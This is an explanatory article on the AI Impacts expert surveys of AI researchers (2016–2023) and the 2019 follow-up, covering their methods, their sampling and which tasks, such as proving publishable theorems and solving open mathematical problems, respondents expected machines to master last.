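# The tasks AI researchers expect machines to master last

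## How researchers are asked when AI will manage a task

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. In one part, respondents estimate how soon machines will be able to do concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel.

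In October 2023, the surveyed researchers gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming possible for AI within ten years. They expected six to take longer to reach an even chance: working out the equations that govern a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, wiring a new house, researching and writing a machine-learning paper, proving new theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The count comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which covers the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds and was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025. Each task's date is the year in which the average of about 250 people's probabilities passes one half for a particular wording of success, so it may not match any single respondent's view.

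### "AI-hard" problems and testable tasks

Computer scientists have older terms for the problems machines might master last. They call a problem "AI-complete" or "AI-hard" when they believe no program could solve it without something close to general human intelligence. The usual examples are understanding ordinary language and interpreting a visual scene. "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for problems linked so that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for a large class. This link has been proved, but nobody has a comparable proof for AI-hard problems, so researchers apply the label based on what they believe a solution would take.

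The belief that a task is AI-hard is difficult to test. If a program translated well but failed at most other things, one could conclude either that translation was never AI-hard or that the program does not really translate, and the concept gives no way to choose between the two. Calling a task AI-hard also doesn't predict when machines will manage it.

A list of tasks with written success conditions avoids most of this. The laundry task, for example, requires a machine to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A forecaster can predict when that will happen, and someone else can later check the prediction, without either needing a theory of intelligence. Some conditions are less precise. One task is to write a novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list, and people could disagree about whether a book that never made the list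 qualifies. Another is to give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct. The list is also limited to the 39 tasks AI Impacts included, so the task expected to take longest is only the last of those.

### The wording of the questions

Respondents estimate when a task will become "feasible", defined as the point when one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year". They are told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Anyone checking the estimates later can therefore treat a working demonstration as proof that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since the laboratories may have had no reason to build the system. The definition limits cost only to what a very rich laboratory could spend.

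Two further questions cover all human work and take cost into account. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do "every task" better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and are reminded to "Think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI is the survey's closest equivalent to the older idea of an AI-complete problem.

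The two definitions describe almost the same thing, yet the 2023 respondents put their 50% dates at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The questions also differ in that respondents asked about HLMI are asked to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption", while those asked about FAOL first estimate dates for four specific occupations.

All the timing questions come in two forms, and AI Impacts assigns each respondent at random to one of them for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent names the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent gives the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The HLMI question uses 40 years in place of 50, a slip from an early round that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

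The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, but the fixed-years form has produced later dates in every round that Grace and colleagues report. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years ahead among people who answered in that form and 17 years ahead among the others. Grace, Stewart and colleagues write in the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight, which gave an HLMI date 24 years ahead. Every 50% date in the survey is a similar compromise between two groups whose separate answers would differ noticeably.

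### From three numbers to a date

Whichever form they get, respondents give three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The analysts clean these answers first. In 2023 they discarded answers that were incomplete, non-numerical, or impossible because the probability that a task had become feasible fell over time. This removed at most 8% of nearly 17,800 answers. If someone had typed the calendar year "2033" when asked for a number of years, they changed it to 10. If someone had written "never", they entered 100,000,000 years.

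Next they draw a smooth curve as near as possible to each person's three points. The curve is a cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the probability F(t) that the task is feasible within t years:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θ^k) × ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k), the gamma function at k, is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve cannot match every set of three points exactly, so the fit is often approximate. The cumulative probability starts at zero on the day of the survey and always climbs towards 100%, so a person who thinks a task may well prove impossible can only express this as a very late date.

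AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a web page that documents the round, defines the "aggregate forecast" as the average of all the individual curves, so its value for each future year is the mean of everyone's probabilities for that year. The 50% date is the year in which that mean reaches one half.

Averaging probabilities can give a very different result from averaging dates, as an invented example shows. Suppose two respondents both have curves with shape k = 1, so that the gamma curve reduces to the exponential F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ), or equivalently 1 − 2^(−t/m) for a median of m years. The first has a median of 5 years and would have answered the fixed-probabilities form with roughly nine months, 5 years and 17 years. The second has a median of 50 years and would have answered about 8, 50 and 166 years.

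| Years from now | First respondent | Second respondent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 12.9% | 44.0% |
| 13 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 24.2% | 59.0% |
| 27.5 | 97.8% | 31.7% | 64.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The average reaches one half at about 13 years, when 2^(−t/5) + 2^(−t/50) = 1. At 27.5 years, the midpoint of the two medians, the average is already near 65%. The early respondent's probability gets most of the way to 100% while the late respondent's is still low, so her forecast has more influence on the date.

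Making a late forecast even later therefore changes the combined date little. If the second respondent's median were 500 years instead of 50, the combined date would move from 13 years to about 25. If four respondents in five had a median of 5 years and the fifth said "never", the average probability would pass 50% after about 7 years, though it would never reach 80%. This is presumably why Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the exact number they substituted for "never".

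When experts disagree widely about a task, the 50% date may not be close to any expert's own estimate. In the example, the averaged curve reaches 50% at 13 years, but neither respondent's median is near that. The curve passes 25% at about 4 years and 75% at about 50, and this wide range reflects their disagreement. The 50% date would be even less reliable if the respondents were more confident. If the first were nearly sure of year 5 and the second nearly sure of year 50, the average would rise to about one half soon after year 5 and stay there for decades, and tiny details of the two curves would determine when it crossed 50%. Grace and colleagues publish the range from 25% to 75% alongside each date, and for contested tasks that range is more informative than the date.

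The fixed-years form is also better suited to late tasks, because its earliest question is about a date ten years ahead. When a task's 50% date is closer than that, people who answered in this form have given no estimate for any year that early, and the date depends on how the fitted curve runs between zero and their first point. For tasks dated more than ten years out, their answers lie on both sides of the date.

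### Who answers

AI Impacts collects the names of everyone who published at certain venues in the previous year, regardless of reputation, and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences, though in 2022 it invited only a random half of these researchers. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

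AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 researchers and found working addresses for 18,459 of them. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered $50 to everybody. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

A total of 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 738 respondents and a rate of 17% in 2022. The change of venues seems not to have spoiled comparisons between the two rounds. When Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two original conferences with the rest of the 2023 sample, the 50% dates differed by less than a year for all but two of the tasks they checked.

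Each respondent gets four of the 39 tasks, drawn at random, so that each task collects around 250 estimates, about half of them in each framing. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that these small groups, each less than a tenth of the sample, are deliberate. Some readers have taken such numbers as a sign that most people skipped the question. In 2023, people who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one, on when AI researchers' own jobs could be automated. Because the tasks are assigned at random, each group of 250 is a fair sample of the respondents, though not necessarily of the field.

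### Self-selection and skill at forecasting

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If those who did mostly had strong views about the future of AI, the forecast dates would reflect their views rather than the profession's.

Grace and colleagues reply first that the 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. They cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but an expected rate of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. The *FAQ* also cites a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which was about 50% larger and had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did no worse than others, but not that 15% is enough.

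Enthusiasts are unlikely to dominate the 2023 survey's sample. When asked how much thought they had given to the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only 7.6% of respondents chose "a great deal". The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. Of those who started, 95% finished.

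The researchers also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with 1,000 citations or more responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these traits had no statistically significant association with what respondents said about when HLMI would arrive or what its consequences would be. But respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a more representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

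These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but AI Impacts designed much of its defence around the probability that AI causes human extinction. Its strongest argument is that people who had hardly thought about the social impacts of advanced AI gave the same median for that risk as everyone else. The *FAQ* gives no similar evidence for the dates of individual tasks. The shortage of industry researchers may matter more for those dates, because the definition of "feasible" depends on what the best-resourced laboratories could do within a year, and people who work in industry are the most likely to know that.

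Another criticism is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting their progress. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They describe their participants as "AI experts, not forecasting experts" and note that specialists in other subjects have a poor record as forecasters. They also see reasons for doubt in their own data, where respondents disagree so much that most of them must be far wrong, and a change of framing that should make no difference can double the number of years they predict.

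But they point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace argues in the *FAQ* that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that stated guesses from informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. This is a good reason to ask researchers but a weaker reason to trust the years they give, and Grace herself recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

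The order of the tasks may be more reliable than the dates. A random sample from the same pool of researchers answers about each task, with the same mix of the two framings, so a general tendency to guess too early or too late would shift all the dates but leave the order mostly unchanged.

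## The first task list, 2016

The first round of the survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. Its organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML, and 352 of them, or 21%, responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some overlap, and that their median career length was six years. Non-respondents had on average spent longer in the field (11.1 years, compared with 8.6 for respondents) and had more citations. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper in 2018.

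The list had 32 tasks, and between 24 and 52 people estimated when machines would be able to do each one, far fewer than in 2023. Respondents were asked for their "current best guesses", and the whole survey was expected to take 12 minutes, according to the opening page of the questionnaire, which AI Impacts has put online as *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

### How the 32 tasks came about

Grace and colleagues write that they developed their questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts (2016) describes the items on the list as "relatively well specified AI tasks designed for forecasting". Grace and colleagues give no rule for choosing the tasks, but the wording of the tasks offers some clues.

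Many of the tasks were the next step after a recent result. A robot had just learned to join single large LEGO pieces, so one task was to assemble any LEGO set from the instructions. A type of neural network had learned to add numbers much longer than any in its training data, so another task was to learn to sort such numbers. The Angry Birds task came from an existing competition for programs that play the game. Other tasks were achievements or kinds of work that people outside the field would recognise, such as writing a Top 40 song or a good high-school history essay, or handling phone banking without annoying customers more than a human operator would.

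Few of the tasks are near the limit of human intellectual ability. The respondents gave 20 of the 32 an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, probably as much because of the choice of tasks as because of optimism about AI. This choice made the forecasts easier to check (*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* later rated them "fairly good"), but it left only a handful of tasks to show what researchers thought would take longest.

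### The tasks with the latest dates

The table below lists the ten tasks that researchers expected machines to master last. The 50% dates come from Grace and colleagues. The last two columns show the median raw answers in the two framings, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Task | Respondents | 50% date (years from 2016) | Years to an even chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 50 years (fixed years) |
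|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and think of the theorems too | 31 | 43.4 | 50 | 40% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 45 | 33.8 | 35 | 50% |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 27 | 33.0 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 60% |
| Translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual document | 35 | 16.6 | 20 | 95% |
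| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 52 | 14.8 | 10 | 80% |
| Play a random computer game like a human novice after ten minutes' practice | 44 | 12.4 | 10 | 80% |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km in a city, on two legs | 28 | 11.8 | 10 | 95% |
| Turn a short video of a scene into one from a very different angle | 42 | 11.6 | 10 | 99% |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 38 | 11.4 | 10 | 90% |

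The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Its problems have known solutions, but the best young mathematicians find them difficult.

Respondents put journal-quality theorems, the Putnam and the bestseller at 33 years or more, and all the other tasks at less than 18. Those three were late whether people named a year or gave probabilities. The other dates in the table depend much more on how the question was asked. For the Go task, people who named a year gave a median of eight and a half years, while those who gave probabilities put its chance within 20 years at only 25%. The published 17.6 years is a compromise that neither group would have been likely to offer. The same is true, a little less strongly, of the virtual world task, which got 10 years from the first group and a 40% chance within 20 years from the second.

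The theorem task is striking for another reason. The same survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away. That is less than two years after the date for theorems. Different people answered the two questions, and averaged forecasts needn't fit together neatly, but as a group these researchers seem to have treated original mathematics as close to the last thing machines would learn. (They dated one occupation, AI researcher, later still, at 80 years or more in each region that Grace and colleagues compared.)

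At the other end of the list, respondents expected a machine to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within 3 years and to win the World Series of Poker within 3.6. Next came folding laundry as fast as a shop employee (5.6 years), beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II (6), learning to sort long lists of numbers (6.2) and outplaying human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice (6.6). The laundry estimate is surprising because respondents gave a robot an even chance of matching a shop employee four years before they gave a program an even chance of writing a decent school essay (9.6).

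Some of the late tasks became better known than others because the paper's main chart includes only tasks that fit a short label. It leaves out the virtual world, the undeciphered language, the random computer game and the new camera angle. Readers who looked only at the chart would have seen mathematics, a novel and Go at the late end, and little sign that researchers also expected learning from scarce information to come late.

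### What AI could do in 2016

Respondents gave years or probabilities for the tasks, not reasons, and Grace and colleagues do not explain why particular tasks came last. The closest the survey comes to an explanation is in a separate question about what outsiders misunderstand about AI research. Of the 74 people who described a misunderstanding, AI Impacts counted 13 who thought others underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, and nine more who thought others underestimate the distance to generality and to "open-ended tasks". Only two thought people overestimate the distance to strong AI. As an explanation, open-endedness would fit the theorems and the novel fairly well, but not the Putnam, where every question has a definite answer.

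The state of the technology is a better guide, and the organisers described some of it in their notes on the tasks. Deep networks often needed hundreds of labelled examples to recognise a new kind of object. DeepMind's program for Atari games outperformed professional game testers on 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play, and it struggled with games such as Frostbite that require planning towards intermediate goals. AlphaGo, the company's Go program, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, had probably played about 50,000 in his life.

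The early dates for StarCraft and poker made sense at the time. Both games have a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself for as long as the computing budget allows. The Go task, by contrast, limits the machine to a human lifetime's worth of games. A machine had already mastered Go without that limit, so the 17.6-year forecast is only for learning it from so few games. The tasks involving a virtual world, a random computer game and a single bilingual document restrict experience in a similar way. The 20-minute Atari task is an exception, since it also restricts practice but was given an early date, though the machine only has to beat novices on half the games.

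Mathematics and writing were further off for a more basic reason. In 2016, learning to sort a list was still a research problem. One kind of network, the Neural Turing Machine, had failed to learn a method that worked on lists much longer than those it trained on. Another had succeeded, but its designers had trained it on records of each step of the solution. Finding a new theorem and proving it in dozens of dependent steps was far beyond this. There is also no automatic way to score whether a theorem or novel is good.

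Neither point fully explains why respondents expected the Putnam to take so long. They may have judged it partly by how hard it is for people, which the task description stresses, but nothing in the survey can confirm or rule this out.

### The 2019 follow-up

Three years later, two members of the 2016 team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, worked on a second survey, separate from the AI Impacts series. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that in September and October 2019 they contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. A technical error had removed some questions for part of the sample, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. They received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. They also recontacted all 352 people who had answered in 2016.

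Each participant estimated when machines would master three tasks. Eighteen of the survey's tasks came from the 2016 list, including the theorem, Putnam, bestseller and virtual-world tasks, but not the Go or undeciphered-language tasks. Zhang and colleagues dropped poker because the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals that July. They added a few tasks with clear outcomes, such as building an IKEA chair faster than the median human and winning the final of a leading hacking competition.

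The definition of success also changed between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 a task only had to be feasible for a leading laboratory, while in 2019 someone had to have "achieved and made public" the result. This makes forecasts easier to check and should push dates later, since a laboratory may be able to do something long before it does it. Under the stricter standard, a novel has to reach the bestseller list, not just be good enough to.

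Zhang and colleagues combined the answers in a new way. Instead of averaging everyone's fitted curves, they took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters, and drew a single curve from those two numbers. A few extreme answers affect this curve less. They applied both methods to both surveys:

| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2019, averaged curves | 2016, median parameters | 2019, median parameters |
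|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 2059.8 | 2041.8 | 2056.0 | 2044.1 |
| Putnam | 2050.3 | 2031.8 | 2059.9 | 2030.6 |
| Bestseller | 2049.5 | 2034.8 | 2058.8 | 2034.1 |
| Virtual world | 2031.3 | 2030.8 | 2041.1 | 2034.6 |
| Laundry | 2022.1 | 2025.8 | 2024.1 | 2026.2 |
| Angry Birds | 2019.4 | 2021.7 | 2020.6 | 2022.8 |

In the 2016 columns, median parameters put the Putnam last, the bestseller next to last and theorems third from last, so the original list's order for these three was never firm. It rested on few and widely scattered answers. The 18 people who named a year for the Putnam in 2016 gave waits of 5 to 1,000 years for an even chance that machines could do it.

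In 2019, researchers expected the three latest tasks 12 to 29 years sooner than they had in 2016, depending on the task and the method, even though the new standard was harder to meet. The wait for the early tasks hardly changed. Laundry, for example, was still about six years away. The theorem task came last by either method, and none of the new tasks was expected nearly as late. But the long gap between the three latest tasks and all the others had mostly closed.

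The 2019 survey's fixed-years questions covered only the next 1, 5 and 10 years, so any date in the 2040s derived from them is partly an extrapolation. But curve-fitting cannot be the whole explanation, because the raw answers changed too. Among people who named years, the median time until a 50% chance of success fell from 50 years to 20 for theorems, from 35 to 12.5 for the Putnam and from 30 to 15 for the bestseller. The median estimate of the chance of success within ten years rose from 5% to 50% for the Putnam and from 1% to 20% for the bestseller.

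Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bestseller's date may reflect recent advances in language processing with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, but they are cautious about the size of the shifts. A test of whether chance alone could explain the distance between the two years' curves gave p-values of 0.012 for the Putnam, 0.055 for the bestseller and 0.27 for theorems, without correcting for the fact that 18 tasks were tested. With about 40 forecasts per task, even a shift of a decade or more could be noise.

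It is also unclear whether anyone had changed their mind. Only 41 of the 2016 respondents gave usable task forecasts again. They got the same tasks as before, so just two of them gave dates for theorems both times, two for the Putnam and one for the bestseller. The person who dated the bestseller put it 50 years away in 2016 and 70 years away in 2019. Across all tasks, the returning respondents who named years gave slightly longer waits than before (p = 0.04). The stricter standard of success could explain this, but equally, the earlier dates of 2019 could have come mainly from researchers who had not taken part the first time.

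## The 2022 and 2023 surveys and the four tasks beyond ten years

AI Impacts first repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, from 12 June to 3 August. The new survey used the same 32 tasks, with small edits to keep the descriptions accurate. Of the 738 respondents, 73% finished the survey. If each respondent received four tasks, as in 2023, each task got about 90 estimates, roughly twice as many as in 2016. The respondents' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 forecast.

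The third survey followed fourteen months later, in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks. AI Impacts kept all 32 earlier tasks, including any its researchers thought a machine had already done, and added seven.

### The seven new tasks

Three of the additions are software jobs. They are building a website that can take payments, finding and fixing a vulnerability in open-source software with more than 100,000 users, and downloading an open-source language model and fine-tuning it (training it a little further) until it scores better on a chosen test. Two more are replicating a published machine-learning study and carrying out and writing up a new one. The last two are wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

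Grace and colleagues do not explain why they chose these seven tasks. They say only that they tried out new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, which AI Impacts says took several rounds. All seven descriptions require the machine to work without further human input, and four let it start from a one-sentence description. None of the 32 older tasks rules out further human input in those words, although the theorem task does say "autonomously". By 2023 a person could coax a chatbot through parts of many jobs, so the organisers probably wanted to know when a machine would complete a whole job alone. The old list also had nothing on AI research itself, and Grace and colleagues cite the fine-tuning task as an example of AI contributing to its own progress.

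In 2023, respondents put six tasks more than ten years away, four of which had been added to the survey that year. Of the 32 older tasks, respondents put 12 more than ten years away in 2016 but only two in 2023.

### The order of all 39 tasks

Grace and colleagues publish the dates from the 2023 survey as points on a chart. The table lists the tasks in the chart's order, from the earliest 50% date to the latest.

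| Position | Tasks, earliest first |
|---|---|
| 1–18 | Write simple Python code from a specification; write a good high-school history essay; beat the best players at Angry Birds; answer simple factual questions using the web; win the World Series of Poker; read text aloud like a voice actor; transcribe noisy speech; answer open-ended factual questions using the web; translate text as well as an untrained bilingual; group unfamiliar objects into classes; fake a new song by a particular artist; answer questions that have no settled answer; beat top StarCraft II players from video of the screen; build a payment website (new); handle phone banking; translate speech in a new language learned from subtitled films; beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes; fine-tune a language model (new) |
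| 19–33 | Turn a video into one from a new angle; compose a Top 40 song; recognise an object seen once; beat professional testers at all Atari games; learn to sort long lists; fold laundry; play a random new computer game like a novice; write a bestseller; translate a newly discovered language; explain a machine's moves in a game; assemble any LEGO set; match the best Putnam entrants; outrun the fastest humans over 5 km; beat the best Go players after equal practice; find and patch a security flaw (new) |
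| 34–39 | Work out the equations of a virtual world; replicate a machine-learning paper (new); wire a new house (new); research and write a machine-learning paper (new); prove theorems fit for top journals; solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics (new) |

The forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model by 2028, so the 17 tasks listed before it in the table had dates of 2028 or earlier. The date for writing a bestseller was about 2030, according to a blog post by AI Impacts.

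Some of this order reverses that of 2016. Laundry was expected four years before the school essay then, but in 2023 the essay ranked second and laundry 24th. The Putnam competition and the bestseller, both at least 33 years away in 2016, were now expected within ten years, though the Putnam was still among the last four tasks in that range. Theorems were still more than ten years away. In 2016 they were in a group of three late tasks, all in mathematics or writing. The tasks beyond ten years in 2023 came from mathematics, scientific research and a building trade.

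### Four late tasks or six

In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues write that all but four of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being mastered by machines within ten years, but they then list six exceptions. The version in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research corrects the count to six but omits the list of intervals, which readers can find in the preprint. The order of the six tasks in the journal's chart agrees with the preprint's numbers. The mistaken "four" may come from another chart in the same paper, on changes since 2022, where only four tasks are on the panel with the longer time axis: wiring, writing a machine-learning paper, theorems and the open problem.

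The calendar years below come from adding each interval to 2023, as Grace and colleagues do when they convert 24 years to 2047 for HLMI. Each date could be off by a year because the survey took place in October and the intervals are rounded.

| Task | Part of the success condition | Years ahead | 50% date | On the list since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of a virtual world | "output the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form" | 12 | 2035 | 2016 |
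| Replicate a machine-learning paper | "must meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge" | 12 | 2035 | 2023 |
| Wire a new house | "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" | 17 | 2040 | 2023 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | "of a quality that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference" | 19 | 2042 | 2023 |
| Theorems | "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" publishable in top journals | 22 | 2045 | 2016 |
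| Long-standing open problem | "solve one without more input from humans" | 27 | 2050 | 2023 |

The forecasts for replicating a paper and for the virtual-world task each fell about two years beyond the ten-year line. That margin is too small to put much weight on, because even a modest gap between the two framings would put one group's date for these tasks inside ten years and the other's outside. The forecast for researching and writing a paper was clearly beyond the line, by nine years. Respondents knew this task best, since AI Impacts had found them all through papers at these venues.

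The tasks have different conditions, which affects how their dates should be compared. A human supplies the research question for the machine-learning paper in one sentence, whereas in the theorem task the machine must also think of what to prove. It must also succeed "routinely", so one good result would not be enough. Because the full description includes the word "today", the standard is that of journals in the survey year, even if journals later become more demanding.

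The open-problem task requires a machine to solve any one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems. The description gives the Millennium Prize Problems as an example and also mentions a published collection of unsolved problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and one of those prizes has been awarded. The paper's charts label the task "Millennium Prize", which makes it look narrower and harder than it is. A machine could meet the description by solving the easiest problem on the list, and open problems vary enormously in difficulty. Respondents who pictured the Riemann hypothesis were predicting the date of a different achievement from those who pictured some neglected conjecture.

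In the wiring task, the machine gets a one-sentence instruction and whatever information about the house a human would get. The description sets no time limit and does not mention an electrical inspection. Unlike the LEGO task, it does not require general-purpose hardware, so a robot built only for wiring houses would count. Respondents still expected machines to master wiring much later than the LEGO task.

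The virtual-world task is the least clear of the six. Its example is a game engine in which Newtonian mechanics holds exactly and the machine can experiment with a ball. A language model trained on a physics textbook could state those laws without experimenting. The task tests discovery only if the world's laws are absent from the machine's training data, and the description does not require that.

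HLMI is forecast at 24 years, about two years after theorems, much as in 2016, and three years before the open problem. This order looks contradictory because HLMI requires machines to outperform human workers at "every task", but a three-year gap between two averaged forecasts hardly needs much explanation. One possible defense is that no human worker has solved the problems that remain open, so a machine might match people at everything they can do and still fail to solve one.

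Grace and colleagues write in the journal version that respondents expected machines to write a bestselling novel 20 years before producing publishable theorems or solving a long-standing problem. The forecast dates were about 2030 for the novel, 2045 for the theorems and 2050 for the problem, so 20 years is right for the problem, but the theorems come only about 15 years after the novel.

### How far apart the answers were

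For every task, Grace and colleagues plot the range of years over which the estimated chance of machines being able to do it rises from 25% to 75%, and they describe these ranges as wide even for the nearer tasks. They plot the 33 nearer tasks on an axis of about 20 years. They plot the six later tasks on a 200-year axis with HLMI and three of the four occupations in the survey, although much of that length is needed to fit full automation of labor.

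Yuen's test, reported in the paper's appendix, gives a rough measure of how much people disagreed about each task. It compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who gave the number of years until machines would have an even chance of mastering the task. The test uses trimmed means, which discard a share of the highest and lowest answers before averaging, so a few people who wrote "never" cannot dominate the result. It also gives a confidence interval for the change between the two surveys. Because the tasks had similar numbers of answers within each round, a wide interval mostly reflects disagreement.

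The interval is 14.6 years wide for theorems and 15.7 for the Putnam, but only 1.7 for Angry Birds and 2.9 for the history essay. The virtual-world task, at 7.3 years, and laundry, at 8.1, fall in between. The laundry figure suggests that respondents also disagreed a good deal about robots, even for a task they expected machines to master within ten years. The four late tasks that were new in 2023 have no such figures because there was nothing to compare them with.

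The larger 2023 sample made the average more precise but did not reduce this disagreement. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption on HLMI that the narrower confidence band that year does not mean respondents' predictions had converged. For the six late tasks, the order of the groups is probably more reliable than the order within them. Mathematics came at least five years after wiring a house, but wiring a house and writing a research paper were only two years apart, and a different 250 people could easily have reversed their order.

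### What moved between 2022 and 2023

The 50% dates of 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier between the two rounds, and those of 11 moved later. The average shift was 1.0 years earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0. (Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18. Dividing 2.0 by the square root of 32 would give 0.35, but the average is well clear of zero either way.)

These are shifts in calendar dates, and about 14 months passed between the surveys. If respondents thought a task was five years away in both 2022 and 2023, its date moved about 14 months later. Among respondents who named years, the expected wait became shorter for 27 of the 32 tasks and longer for five.

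The table shows how much the wait for some of the tasks changed, as measured by Yuen's test. A minus sign means the wait became longer.

| Task | Wait shortened by (years) | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 | 0.004 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 0.026 |
| Outrun the fastest humans over 5 km | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 | 0.036 |
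| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 | 0.39 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 | 0.11 |
| Write simple Python code | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 | 0.077 |
| Beat the best Go players after equal practice | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.7 | 0.34 |
| Write a good history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 | 0.091 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 | 0.71 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 | 0.99 |
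| Assemble any LEGO set | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 | 0.69 |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 | 0.058 |

Writing a bestseller moved most, both by this test and in the combined forecast. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for it fell by more than half, which would put the date in the 2022 survey at about 2036 or later. Among the other tasks placed late in the 2016 survey, translating a newly discovered language and the Putnam competition also moved a long way in the combined forecast, but the answers on the Putnam were so scattered that its shift could be due to chance.

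The average answer on theorems was the same in 2022 and 2023. Because the interval extends seven years in either direction, this is weak evidence that opinion was stable, and it doesn't show that opinion changed. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues adds some support for stability. It gave dates between 2041 and 2045 for theorems, even with a stricter standard of success, and the 2023 survey gave 2045.

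The evidence on the virtual-world task conflicts. Respondents who named years put it three and a half years further off in 2023 than in 2022, the largest move in that direction of any task on the list. But Grace and colleagues' chart of the combined forecasts, which sorts tasks by how far their dates moved, places it near the middle, among the tasks whose dates moved earlier. Both results can be true only if respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years came to expect the task considerably sooner. The safest conclusion is that the forecast date did not move in any clear direction.

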